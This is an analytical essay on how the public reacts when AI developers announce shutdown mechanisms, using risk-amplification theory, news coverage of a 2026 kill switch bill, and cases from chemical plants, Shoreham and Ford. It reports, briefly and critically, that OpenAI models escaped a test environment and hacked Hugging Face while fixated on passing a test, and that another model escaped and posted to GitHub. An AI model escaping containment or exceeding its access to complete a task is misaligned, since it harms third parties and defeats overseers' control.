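Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drew criticism for a safeguard that had not failed. In February 2026 its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee that some of the remote staff who assist its cars work in the Philippines. He said they give the cars guidance in difficult situations but do not drive them. Senator Ed Markey objected that having people overseas influence American vehicles was a safety issue.

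Waymo had publicly described its remote assistance in 2024, but many people had not known the helpers' location. Markey objected to who the helpers were and where they worked. Passengers may well have preferred some human help to none, as they did in the trials of automated shuttles with an operator on board.

People who had assumed the cars needed no human help would still have been unpleasantly surprised, much like the students who learned that their professor used AI for grading. Learning about the backup late can cause this reaction even when a company has hidden nothing. Cruise's false report was more serious because regulators had asked for a description of the crash and had a right to a complete one.

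The two cases can't show how much each of these things affects public trust. The reactions of senators and regulators are a poor guide to what passengers thought. Researchers could find out by comparing trust among three groups of passengers: one told about remote staff before a ride, one told afterwards, and one told afterwards that the company had denied having any.

### What a developer risks by promising too much

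In the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, the confident announcement earned no extra trust, so a developer would have no reason to overstate what its shutdown mechanism can do. The experiment was small enough that it could have missed a real initial advantage of about 0.2 standard deviations. Even with that advantage, if a publicly known failure led to a loss of 0.34, a confident announcement would increase trust on average only if the chance of such a failure were below about 37%.

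A mechanism that works 95% of the time would reach that level after nine uses, and one that works 99% of the time after about 46. This is a rough guide, because a vaccine announcement is a distant comparison and the calculation assumes that failures become public. It does suggest that if staff use a mechanism regularly, even a very reliable one can't support a promise that it will always work.

What a developer said about its mechanism beforehand also affects which kind of trust a failure damages. If it said that the mechanism sometimes fails, a failure mainly casts doubt on its competence. If it guaranteed that the mechanism works, people have reason to doubt its honesty too, and will then be less inclined to believe what it publishes about the repair. Perceived risk will probably rise in either case.

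A developer can also overpromise without saying anything false if people imagine a kill switch that works everywhere. If someone downloads a model and uses the copy to cause harm, people who remember the announcement may feel deceived, even though the mechanism worked as designed. The developer could reduce this risk by stating which systems the mechanism can stop, how often it has failed in tests, and that it cannot recall downloaded copies. The vaccine experiments suggest that such a statement could make some people warier of the technology but give them more reason to trust the company.

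## How do news coverage and politics change the message?

Most people who hear about an AI shutdown mechanism probably hear about it from a journalist or politician, who chooses what to repeat and may make it sound more or less frightening than the developer did. The experiments on phone radiation and vaccines leave this step out, because participants read exactly what the researchers had written. In July 2026, OpenAI's report of a security incident became an international story about rogue AI and kill switches within three days.

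### The social amplification of risk framework

Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, wanted to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public alarm. They compared society to a stereo receiver, which can make a signal louder or quieter and filter out parts of it. In outline, the process works like this:

1. Something happens, such as an accident, or someone publishes information about a risk.
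2. Scientists, companies or officials describe it, leaving out most of the details.
3. Journalists, activists, politicians and friends pass the description on. Kasperson and colleagues called everyone who does this an "amplification station". At each station, people select parts of the message, interpret them and add values or images of their own.
4. The audience judges the message using rules of thumb, their values and the opinions of people around them. They then accept the risk, ignore it or act against it.
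5. Their reactions have secondary effects, such as new regulations, lost sales or distrust of similar technologies. These effects can become news too, and then the process starts again.

Secondary effects can hurt companies that had nothing to do with the original event. In one of the paper's examples, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination and ordered it destroyed. Rival French cheesemakers were delighted until worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, regardless of who made it. An AI developer could likewise lose customers because of a competitor's accident.

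Distrust can also spread between technologies. *The social amplification of risk framework* (Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of British workshops about new ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Participants remembered the controversy over fracking, complained that "they told us it was safe", and doubted the assurances about carbon removal too.

Attenuation, the opposite of amplification, occurs when people pay less attention to a hazard than experts think it deserves. The 1988 paper's examples include smoking, radon gas in homes and driving without a seat belt. Attenuation helps people cope, since nobody can worry about everything, but it can also delay a response. According to a study in the 2022 review, muted public reactions to the early signs of the US opioid crisis allowed it to grow into a national emergency.

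Kasperson and colleagues thought four features of the information were especially important: how much of it there is, whether people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its words bring to mind. "Nuclear", for example, may make people think of mushroom clouds. They also doubted that reassuring claims could cancel out frightening ones, even in balanced coverage. If they were right, a developer can't count on a calm explanation of its safeguards to offset an alarming headline.

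### Signal value

The framework also includes an idea from a 1987 article by Paul Slovic, one of the paper's co-authors. He argued that people react to an event partly according to its "signal value", meaning what it seems to reveal about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider concern because people understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause far more, because people may conclude that nobody fully understands or controls the technology and that worse accidents will follow.

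The 1988 paper gives several examples of events with high signal value. News that chemicals have spread beyond a hazardous waste site suggests that the managers are not in control. When officials resign on grounds of conscience, people may conclude that the managers are hiding something.

Both have close parallels in AI. A model's escape from a test environment resembles a leak from a waste dump, and it can have high signal value even if it does little damage. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*).

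A safeguard can also have signal value, which would help explain the alarm effect. News coverage can spread that effect to people who never read the company's announcement.

### From an incident report to a kill switch bill

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The company used fairly dramatic language, calling this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and describing the models as "going to extreme lengths". But it explained that they were "hyperfocused" on solving a test, and it did not use the word "rogue" or propose a kill switch. It promised stricter controls, better monitoring and stronger containment.

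The next day, the German broadcaster DW used the word "rogue" in the headline *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). The word is understandable for models that broke into another company's computers, but it suggests rebellion, whereas OpenAI had described an excessive effort to pass a test. The headline also attributed the description to OpenAI, so readers could easily have thought the company had used the word.

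Other details changed as well. OpenAI had said that several models were involved, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased one. A photo caption in DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), published on 24 July, merged the two into "a pre-release OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Sol". The headline also attributed a proposal by two members of Congress to the "US". In an experiment that Kasperson and colleagues cite in their 2022 review, messages about a risk similarly became shorter and less accurate as they passed along a chain of ten people.

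On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. Congress, 2026), which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. In their press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they cited the incident as proof that the danger was "no longer theoretical". They mentioned only GPT-5.6 Sol, which they said "went rogue".

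The sponsors also cited the AI Policy Institute's finding that 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch. They claimed these voters supported "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability", although the pollsters had not specified any mechanism.

The sponsors seem to have started work on the bill before the incident became public. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as responsible. The sponsors also had another reason to act, because in June the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that temporarily cut off access to two Anthropic models, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* explains. The incident probably brought the bill more attention and may have affected when the sponsors introduced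 it.

Other politicians responded to the same events with different proposals. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that lawmakers already worried about hacking by AI were also pushing for incident reports and compulsory testing. Six members of the House proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) mentioned that proposal in its text, but only the kill switch made the headline. A "kill switch" is shorter to name and easier to picture than an accredited security audit.

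Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said the incident proved that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). That lesson suited his company's business, which is hosting openly available models. OpenAI, which sells advanced models, argued that advanced models could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. In the framework's terms, both companies attached their own values to the event as they passed it on.

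Supporters of the bill differed in how alarming they sounded. In the press release, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", while Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI referred to the risk of human extinction. A journalist could have made the bill sound reassuring or alarming by choosing which of them to quote. Roll Call instead quoted two other supporters, one of whom pointed to a "gap" in the law, so its readers learned that someone had proposed a safeguard and that no law yet required one.

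### One name for many measures

People were already talking about AI kill switches before July. In an interview broadcast on 15 April, Fox Business asked President Trump whether AI needed safeguards or a kill switch, and he replied that "there should be", according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). After the incident, the name came to cover an even wider range of measures:

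- Lieu and Moran applied it to slowing or suspending a model as well as shutting it down.
- Giella included a permission control that takes away an AI system's internet access.
- The software company MuleSoft sold an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs to do its work.
- The Center for a New American Security had proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid license, an idea that Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) called the "ultimate kill switch".

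Foreign governments saw a "kill switch" as a threat to their own access to American AI, whereas Lieu saw it as protection against the AI itself. They were worried about Washington's apparent control over American models used around the world. Politico noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology.

A company that announces a way to stop its own models can't choose which of these meanings people have in mind. The broad label also confuses policy arguments. According to Giella, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates dismissed the debate because AI systems can't yet take over computers by themselves and resist a shutdown, and said lawmakers should require monitoring instead. This is a reasonable objection to the image of a machine that fights its operators, but a weaker one to the bill, because the best time to require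 a shutdown mechanism is while people can still shut the systems down.

Opponents of kill switches can spread the frightening image too. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (29 July 2026) begins by asking readers to imagine a rogue AI disabling air traffic control while planes are in the air. It attributes the bill to science fiction scenarios of this kind and argues that a kill switch would bring about the disaster. Readers who are convinced could end up less supportive of the bill and more afraid of AI. On the same day, Fortune's reporter also drew on fiction, comparing a printed copy of the incident report to a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel" (Fortune, 2026).

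### Reassurance from Washington and a study in California

President Trump mostly tried to calm people. Axios quoted him on 10 September as saying that "we" would "always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that month, Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 13 September 2026). He also said that AI would bring "more good than bad" (Hagstrom, *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, 14 September 2026).

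In the framework's terms, these were attempts at attenuation, but they did not calm everyone. Raw Story's *'So striking': Trump's 'little robot' quip amid AI uproar alarms analyst* (2026) presented another of Trump's jokes as evidence that he was dismissing the risks, and reported that it had alarmed the liberal commentator David Pakman. The 1988 paper gives a similar example of signal value. When regulators say that a pollutant poses very little risk compared with other hazards, some people conclude that the regulators don't care about those who will be harmed.

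Trump also promised a safeguard without giving any details when he mentioned a "little gear." In the vaccine experiments, vague reassurance lowered trust in health authorities. No study has tested Trump's remark, and his supporters may well have reacted differently from the participants.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took the opposite approach. On 18 September he signed an executive order that asked experts to consider independent audits and an emergency shutoff for frontier models. The order did not require a shutoff, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Five days later, he named four experts in a press release, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026). The full headline referred to "advancing creation of a 'kill switch'", while the text listed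 a mandatory shutoff among the "proposals under consideration". Someone who read only the headline could easily have believed that the state was already building a shutoff.

The press release opened with "While Donald Trump remains unplugged". Newsom was presenting the possible safeguard as evidence that he took the danger seriously and the president did not. A developer that announces a shutdown mechanism usually wants people to feel safer, but a politician who proposes one may benefit if people feel they are in danger and believe his opponent has ignored that danger.

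Kasperson and colleagues expected that when a risk becomes a campaign issue, opinions polarize and people then interpret new information according to their side. The American debate fits this only partly. Newsom and Trump were on different sides, but the main bills were not partisan. Lieu's co-sponsor was a Republican, and so was Senator John Kennedy, whose AI Emergency Button Act the Senate blocked in September. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for an off switch differed by only five points between Democrats and Republicans. A much larger gap on the same question in 2027 would be some evidence of polarization.

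### Experiments on news about AI

News coverage probably matters more for AI than for familiar technologies. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) points out that the media can influence opinion, especially when people have little personal experience of a technology. This may be less true of chatbots now that so many people use them, but almost nobody has seen a frontier developer shut down a dangerous model.

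*The guarded engagement loop*, a 2026 paper that applies the framework to the adoption of generative AI, cites a large study of news around the world, which found that most headlines about AI were neutral. Among the rest, negative headlines outnumbered positive ones.

In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) compared news of AI with other science news. In March and April 2024, they gave 1,491 Americans three short texts, one each on language, medicine and dating. One group read about AI in each field, and the other read about research that did not involve AI. After each text, participants rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they trusted the advance, based on the information provided.

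| Field | AI text | Other text | Difference in trust, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language through rhythm | −0.75 |
| Medicine | Software that detects cervical cancer in images | mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | −0.23 |
| Dating | Chatbots such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | −1.22 |

People trusted the AI advance less in all three fields, but this doesn't show that news about AI lowers trust. Every participant read some news, so we don't know how much they would have trusted AI without it. The texts also differed in more than whether they mentioned AI. In two of the three fields, one group read about a product and the other about a discovery in human biology or psychology, so a person could object to a chatbot girlfriend, for example, while accepting that dopamine plays a part in love.

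The participants' other answers suggest that fear explains only part of the distrust of AI. Fear accounted for an estimated 16% of the difference in trust for language, 10% for dating and 7% for medicine. In dating, doubts about the benefit to society accounted for 27%. These figures are rough because participants rated their trust, fear and excitement at the same time. Participants rated the advance itself, not the company behind it, so the experiment can't show how news of a shutdown mechanism affects trust in a developer.

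Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation*, applied the framework more directly. They recruited 491 people, most of them through a Chinese research platform, and described an AI system for health questions. One version of the description emphasized convenience, while the other emphasized wrong answers, missed warning signs and the dangers of relying on AI too much. Half of the participants read that the system was a general chatbot, and the other half read that it was designed for medical consultation. Participants also read that an earlier user had found the system either better or worse than expected.

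The text about dangers raised perceived risk by about one standard deviation, based on the published F value. That is several times the effect of precautions in the phone radiation experiments. Part of the increase may be recall, since participants had read a list of possible harms just before the researchers asked them about harm. On average, the text changed neither people's attitude toward using the system nor their intention to use it. The results still show that coverage can make people see a technology as more dangerous without making them less willing to use it.

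The participants with the most favorable attitude had read about the dangers of AI, then about a medical system that exceeded a user's expectations. Among people who had read both the warnings and a favorable report, those told the system was medical rated its use 1.21 points higher on a seven-point scale than those told it was a general chatbot. In the other combinations, the medical label made little or no difference. Perhaps evidence of competence matters more once people have a reason to worry. If so, a developer might gain more from describing a well-tested shutdown mechanism after a frightening news story than before one, although a medical label is only loosely comparable to a shutdown mechanism.

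Liu and Zhang tested only one step of the framework. Their participants read a single text, and the study did not cover what happens when people share a text, argue about it or draft a bill based on it.

### Criticisms of the framework

Early critics Rayner and Rip objected that the framework treats the experts' estimate of a risk as correct and the public's view as a distortion of it. The 1988 paper had already denied this, stating that there is "no such thing as 'true' (absolute) and 'distorted' (socially determined) risk". But the denial is hard to reconcile with the paper's aim of explaining why people react so strongly to risks that are minor "as assessed by technical experts". In their 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues still defined amplification by comparing public concern with expert assessments.

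Experts have no agreed assessment of AI's dangers against which to judge news coverage. Gates thought the talk of unstoppable machines showed how little some people understood, while researchers at Anthropic were warning that rogue AI could destroy humanity. Anyone who says the press exaggerated the danger in July has to decide which of them was right. Readers can much more easily establish that a caption merged two models or that OpenAI never wrote "rogue", because anyone can check the disclosure. The researchers Busby and Duckett suggest a similar approach, studying how groups form views about a contested risk without treating one group's view as the standard.

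A related complaint, raised in a blog post by the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research center, is that it isn't clear whether the coverage or the risk gets amplified. According to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority, Wardman and Löfstedt argue that a message can spread further on social media without amplifying the risk to the same extent.

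The other main objection is that the framework can fit any outcome after the event. If a disclosure causes an uproar, one can call it amplification, and if people ignore it, one can call it attenuation. The 1988 paper called the work a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it could lead to predictions. In response to the objection, the 2022 review says it is "a conceptual framework and not a theory", and that it helps researchers organize evidence and find hypotheses to test. The review also reports that the researchers who studied the opioid crisis found the framework useful for organizing historical information but not for prediction.

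This reply is fair, but it concedes most of the objection. Calling the events of July "amplification" describes them without explaining why they happened. Individual links in the process can still be tested, as Liu and Zhang did. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* gives another example, from research on genetically modified food. As media attention to the risks grew, people saw the food as riskier and less beneficial. The alarm seemed to fade when coverage declined, but people's opinion of the benefits stayed low for at least a year. If AI followed the same pattern, a survey that asked only about danger could miss a lasting drop in how beneficial people think AI is.

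Such studies are still too rare. The 2022 review notes that researchers have put more effort into measuring media coverage than into studying how it changes people's perceptions.

### What the July case cannot show

The incident and the proposed kill switch became national news within two days of each other. If someone became more worried about AI that week, the cause could have been the break-in, the safeguard, the way journalists described either of them, or other alarming news. According to Axios, OpenAI had reported on 20 July, the day before the Hugging Face disclosure, that a different model had escaped a test environment and posted to the software site GitHub.

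The public may not have become more worried. In Quinnipiac's March and September polls, about the same share of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good. Members of Congress reacted strongly, but their reaction doesn't measure public opinion.

The July case is also a poor guide to how people react when a developer announces its own safeguard. Lieu and Moran proposed the kill switch because they thought developers might not have one. OpenAI published its 30-minute rule only in August, after people had been hearing about rogue AI for weeks.

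An experiment could separate the effect of the incident from the effect of the safeguard. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about the incident alone, the shutdown mechanism alone, both, or neither. Half of those who read about the incident could get OpenAI's own description, and the other half a news report that used the word "rogue". If reading about the shutdown mechanism alarmed people who had not read about the incident but reassured those who had, announcing a safeguard would be riskier for a developer when there had been no recent incident than after one.

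## What happened when other industries publicized their emergency plans?

American chemical companies feared that their neighbors would panic if they learned how bad an accident at a plant could be. When the companies had to tell them, almost nobody came to some of the public meetings. On Long Island, a county helped keep a finished nuclear power plant from opening by refusing to plan for an emergency. Ford's 1956 advertisements for car safety neither ruined its sales nor clearly improved them. These cases show how people behaved outside an experiment, but hardly anyone measured people's trust or fear.

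### Worst cases in the Kanawha Valley

In June 1994, the operators of twelve chemical plants around Charleston, West Virginia, told residents what the worst accident at each plant might do. About 250,000 people lived in the area, a river valley with few escape routes. According to the New York Times' *Bracing for the Worst in Chemicals* (1994), Rhône-Poulenc stored 253,600 pounds of methyl isocyanate there, the gas that killed more than 3,000 people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. The company projected that if all of it escaped, the cloud would generally drift over Charleston at a concentration that could kill people exposed for an hour.

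No law yet required the presentation, so the companies decided what counted as a worst case. They chose the complete failure of the largest vessel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which was drafting a rule, might have wanted to include the connected pipes too. The companies also played down the danger. Rhône-Poulenc's plant manager said the plant had not had a leak of more than one pound of the gas in five years.

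About 500 residents attended, and local people called the event enlightening but chilling. Pam Nixon, an activist who had been hospitalized after a 1985 leak, hoped the companies would respond by storing less. EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000) reports that residents later formed groups and pressed the companies to discuss using less toxic substances. Others worked with the industry on a kit for sealing a home during a leak.

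EPA credited the location, a shopping center that people visited on Saturdays anyway. The New York Times, however, reported that the meeting was at the Charleston Civic Center. Both places may have hosted events, but EPA's advice to go where people already are has less support if most of the audience made a special trip.

Neither account includes a survey, so they can't show whether the 500 went home calmer or more worried. The residents also weren't a typical audience. Many already knew the danger because the 1985 leak had put more than 130 people in the hospital. The industry was a major employer, and a National Academies report described residents as generally aware of its "excellent safety record", especially compared with coal mining.

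The hazard remained for years after the presentation, whatever its effect on relations in the valley. In 2008, an explosion at the same plant, then owned by Bayer CropScience, killed two workers and threw debris that nearly pierced a methyl isocyanate tank, according to National Geographic (2014). In 2011, Bayer gave up its plans to make more of the gas, after residents had fought the plant in court for almost 30 years.

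### When every plant had to file a worst case

Congress made such disclosure compulsory in 1990, when it amended the Clean Air Act. EPA's rule required any facility holding more than a set amount of a listed substance to file a risk management plan by June 1999. Each plan covered the facility's worst potential accident, its serious accidents over the previous five years, its prevention measures, and its response in an emergency. About 15,000 facilities filed, according to EPA and the Department of Justice (DOJ).

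According to *Caught in the toxic impact zone*, an article about how to communicate these scenarios, companies feared that the news might "throw everyone into a panic", that activists might disrupt the process, and that unhappy neighbors might try to drive the industry out of town.

People could easily have mistaken the scenarios for forecasts. A company had to assume that its largest vessel would empty within ten minutes in almost still air, and count everyone within the distance the gas could travel in any direction. A real cloud would drift one way and reach only a fraction of those people. The scenarios also didn't include an estimate of how likely the accident was.

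Some members of Congress worried more about terrorists. The House Committee on Commerce subtitled its 1999 hearing *Internet Posting of Chemical "Worst Case" Scenarios* "A Roadmap for Terrorists". That August, the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) stopped the government from giving the scenarios to the public for a year while officials weighed the risk of terrorism against the safety benefits of disclosure. AI developers may have similar security reasons for withholding details of their shutdown and override mechanisms.

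The law let state and local officials tell the public about the scenarios, and it punished only willful disclosure of the restricted material. But EPA found that many officials wouldn't obtain or discuss the information because they were afraid of releasing restricted material by accident.

The same law made facilities hold a public meeting or post a notice summarizing their scenarios. One California public agency held seven meetings. For each, it advertised twice in the local paper and mailed announcements to between 500 and 1,000 nearby households. On average, two to five people came, and only one came to a Friday night meeting. But 500 people attended a meeting in Henderson, Nevada, where there had been two major accidents in 11 years. EPA had heard from only a few facilities, so these turnouts may not be typical.

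The empty room probably means that people hadn't panicked, but it doesn't show that the announcement had reassured them. They may have trusted the plant, or they may have been uninterested, resigned or unaware of the meeting.

People looked up information about chemical hazards when someone made it easy. Local emergency committees held inventories of hazardous chemicals that anyone could ask to see, but they received only about 3,500 requests a year nationwide, or roughly one per committee. Scorecard, a website that ranked polluters and explained the health effects of their releases, had about 600,000 page views a month. A website that compared AI developers' shutdown mechanisms might also attract readers.

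Johnson and Chess (2003), in *Communicating Worst-Case Scenarios*, come closest to measuring the reaction that the industry feared. They held focus groups and surveyed people living near industrial plants, using messages about a hypothetical worst-case accident. People doubted the competence and trustworthiness of those managing the risk. Even people with job ties to the industry were very concerned, although they viewed the industry more favorably than others did. Yet respondents generally welcomed the information and wanted their local companies to provide it.

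Adding text about how industry and government managed accidents did not reassure readers. They reacted much better to the idea of community oversight of plant safety, like the students in Slovic's study who valued a local board that could shut down a nuclear plant. The result is discouraging for a developer that hopes to win trust by describing its own emergency procedures. It also shows that people can want disclosure even when it doesn't comfort them.

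Secrecy also carried risks. A General Chemical plant in California had an accident plan that the public could not see. The plan predicted that no toxic cloud would extend beyond the company's property. After an accident there, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1993) called that prediction "preposterous". In its guidance to plants, EPA (2013) warns that refusing to answer questions makes people suspicious and "willing to assume the worst". This is advice rather than a research finding, but the vaccine experiments are consistent with it.

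The prospect of disclosure changed some companies' behavior. In Delaware and Nevada, some facilities switched chemicals or stored less to avoid having to file a public plan. In Washington, D.C., a wastewater plant voluntarily included scenario details in the public summary of its plan. After the Washington Post used those details in articles about the plant's safety problems, the city's water authority decided to replace the plant's chlorine a year and a half sooner than planned. EPA wanted more disclosure and chose examples that supported it, but in these cases, at least, companies reduced a hazard instead of just describing it better.

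AI developers have no obvious equivalent of a smaller chlorine tank, unless they train less capable models or give them less access to other systems. An engineer at a chemical plant can estimate how far a gas will drift and tell the people within that distance what to do, but a runaway AI agent could cause harm anywhere with an internet connection. AI developers also have nothing as well understood as the chemical properties on which companies based their scenarios.

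### The county that refused to plan

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required every nuclear plant to draw up evacuation plans with state and local governments, according to the regional news site Westfair Online. The Long Island Lighting Company was then building the Shoreham plant in Suffolk County, New York.

In March 1982, Suffolk County's legislature started work on what it hoped would be the best possible emergency plan. The following year, the county decided that it could not evacuate people safely after a serious accident. It told the NRC that the necessary emergency preparedness "does not and will not exist" and asked the agency to end the licensing case. Governor Mario Cuomo ordered state officials not to approve any evacuation plan that LILCO sponsored, according to Wikipedia's *Shoreham Nuclear Power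 Plant*.

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) finished the Shoreham nuclear plant in 1984 and received permission the next year to test it at 5% of full power. To get an operating license, it needed an evacuation plan that had been tested in an exercise. In a White House memo, *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, Roberts (1986) noted that local officials typically took part in these exercises, but Suffolk County had refused. In May 1989, LILCO agreed not to operate the plant, which had cost $6 billion.

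The accidents at Three Mile Island and at Chernobyl in 1986 probably did more than evacuation planning to make Long Island residents afraid of nuclear power, and about two dozen local groups opposed the plant. The planning rule turned a general fear into a practical question, whether everyone could get out in time, and gave the county's answer legal weight. Without the rule, the county could still have objected but would have had much less power to stop the plant.

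The legal record doesn't show how the planning affected residents' perception of the risk. Surveys of people living near reactors can help, although they often have a different purpose. For the NRC, Jones, Walton and Sullivan (2008) held focus groups and ran a national telephone survey in the emergency planning zones around nuclear plants. They wanted to learn what residents knew about protective actions and how much confidence residents had in those actions, because an evacuation plan is of little use if people won't follow it. To find out whether a plan alarms people, researchers would also have to survey them before they receive it.

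Iodine tablets would make a good test. Taken at the right time, they fill the thyroid with ordinary iodine so that it absorbs less radioactive iodine. Authorities in several countries, including France and Switzerland, provide them to people living near reactors. The tablets remind households of the danger and give them a way to protect themselves. Researchers could survey people living just inside and just outside the distribution zone, before and after the tablets arrive. Counting the households that collect their tablets wouldn't show whether the tablets worry them, because some people may leave them at the pharmacy out of confidence and others out of fatalism.

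Even a clear result would be hard to apply to AI, because people take a tablet themselves, much as they use the headset themselves in the phone experiments. Shoreham is also an imperfect comparison, because no US law makes the release of an AI model depend on a county's agreement to its emergency plan. The public can therefore dislike a developer's plan without being able to block the model.

### Did Ford prove that safety doesn't sell?

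According to Ronan's *Seat Belts* (1979), a study for the federal highway safety agency, Ford was the first carmaker to make safety a major theme in its advertising, which it did for its 1956 cars. The cars came with stronger door latches, a safer rearview mirror and a steering wheel that collapsed slowly in a crash. Buyers could add padding for $16, or padding and seat belts for $25. Ford set aside a third of its $21.8 million advertising budget for safety and arranged live television tests in which a crane lifted a car by its seat belt.

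Industry critics whom Ronan cites said General Motors feared that talk of crashes would take the fun out of driving and hurt sales. Some of these critics also believed that GM pressured Ford to end its safety campaign. In late January 1956, with GM's Chevrolet pulling ahead, Ford's managers told the public relations department to play safety down. According to the Henry Ford museum's description of one advertisement, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, the campaign did not increase sales, and many in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell".

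Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%. Ford's share of new car registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%. Ronan therefore argues that safety did sell. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from the enthusiast site Mac's Motor City Garage, is more cautious and finds that Ford neither gained nor lost ground against Chevrolet.

Ronan's figures weaken his argument, because the result for the whole year includes months when Ford was no longer promoting safety. In February 1956, before the new advertisements appeared in March, Ford had about 27% of the market. By the end of the model year it had about 28.5%, so it did a little better after it dropped the theme. The figures give little reason to think that promoting safety attracted buyers. They don't prove that it put buyers off either, since Chevrolet had restyled its cars that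 year and Ford had barely changed its own.

Sales of optional equipment are more encouraging. Between 11% and 14% of buyers ordered seat belts, depending on the count, and 45% ordered padding. Ford boasted that no option in its history had caught on so fast. Only 25% of buyers had chosen an automatic transmission when Ford introduced it, and 4% had chosen power steering. But those options cost far more than a pair of belts, and Ford supplied the belts and padding at cost.

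Demand for seat belts may have been higher than the sales figures suggest, because dealers ran short. Robert McNamara, the Ford vice-president behind the campaign, told Congress that the company suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month.

Temple points out in *Safety first*, an article for car collectors, that most people didn't want to spend money on belts and padding, and at least 86% of Ford buyers did indeed go without belts. Ford still did far better than the carmaker Nash, which installed belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that people had used only 1,000 of them. Ford's belts look like a failure when compared with its total car sales, but not when compared with earlier attempts to interest people in belts.

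None of this shows whether the campaign made people more afraid of driving, which surveys at the time didn't measure. One survey found that almost 60% of car owners understood what the safety equipment was for and associated it with Ford. Another found that 14% of 1956 Ford buyers gave safety as their main reason for buying.

Safety mattered more to carmakers, regulators and customers in the following decade, according to The Henry Ford's *New Ford Seat Belts, an Important Feature of Ford Lifeguard Design*. A 1966 federal law led to compulsory safety standards, so a company that fitted basic equipment no longer had to worry about competitors leaving it out. In the late 1970s, the government began crash-testing new cars and publishing the results. Buyers could then compare cars' safety without relying on the makers' advertisements, and makers with good results had credible evidence to advertise.

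Developers can learn more from this history about independent tests than about demand. Customers have little reason to pay extra for a frontier model's shutdown mechanism because, unlike a seat belt, which protects the buyer, it protects everyone, including people who use a competitor's chatbot. Drivers in 1956 also already knew that cars crash, since about 38,000 Americans had died on the roads in 1954, whereas news of a shutdown mechanism may alert some AI users to dangers they didn't know about.

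### Which conditions went with calm?

The cases differ in several ways that could explain why people reacted as they did.

| | Kanawha Valley | Shoreham | Ford | AI shutdown mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge of the danger | Local leaks | Accidents elsewhere | Everyday experience | Mostly from the news |
| Visible benefit | Jobs | Electricity | Protection for the buyer | Useful AI products |
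| Something people could do | Seal their homes | Evacuate, which the county thought impossible | Wear the belt | Very little |
| Official body able to refuse | None at the time | County and state | None | Depends on the country and the law |
| Outcome | Concern and negotiation | The plant never opened | Modest sales of belts | Not yet clear |

Prior knowledge doesn't seem to be enough to keep people calm. Residents of the Kanawha Valley and Long Island both knew that accidents could happen, but the two groups behaved very differently. In Henderson, earlier accidents probably explain why so many people went to the meeting, but we can't tell from attendance whether they left calm.

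In Johnson and Chess's research, people who thought industry did their community more good than harm viewed the risks more favorably, but they were still very concerned. AI products have hundreds of millions of users, so many people can see a benefit, but few can tell whether that benefit depends on the experimental models that developers most need to be able to stop.

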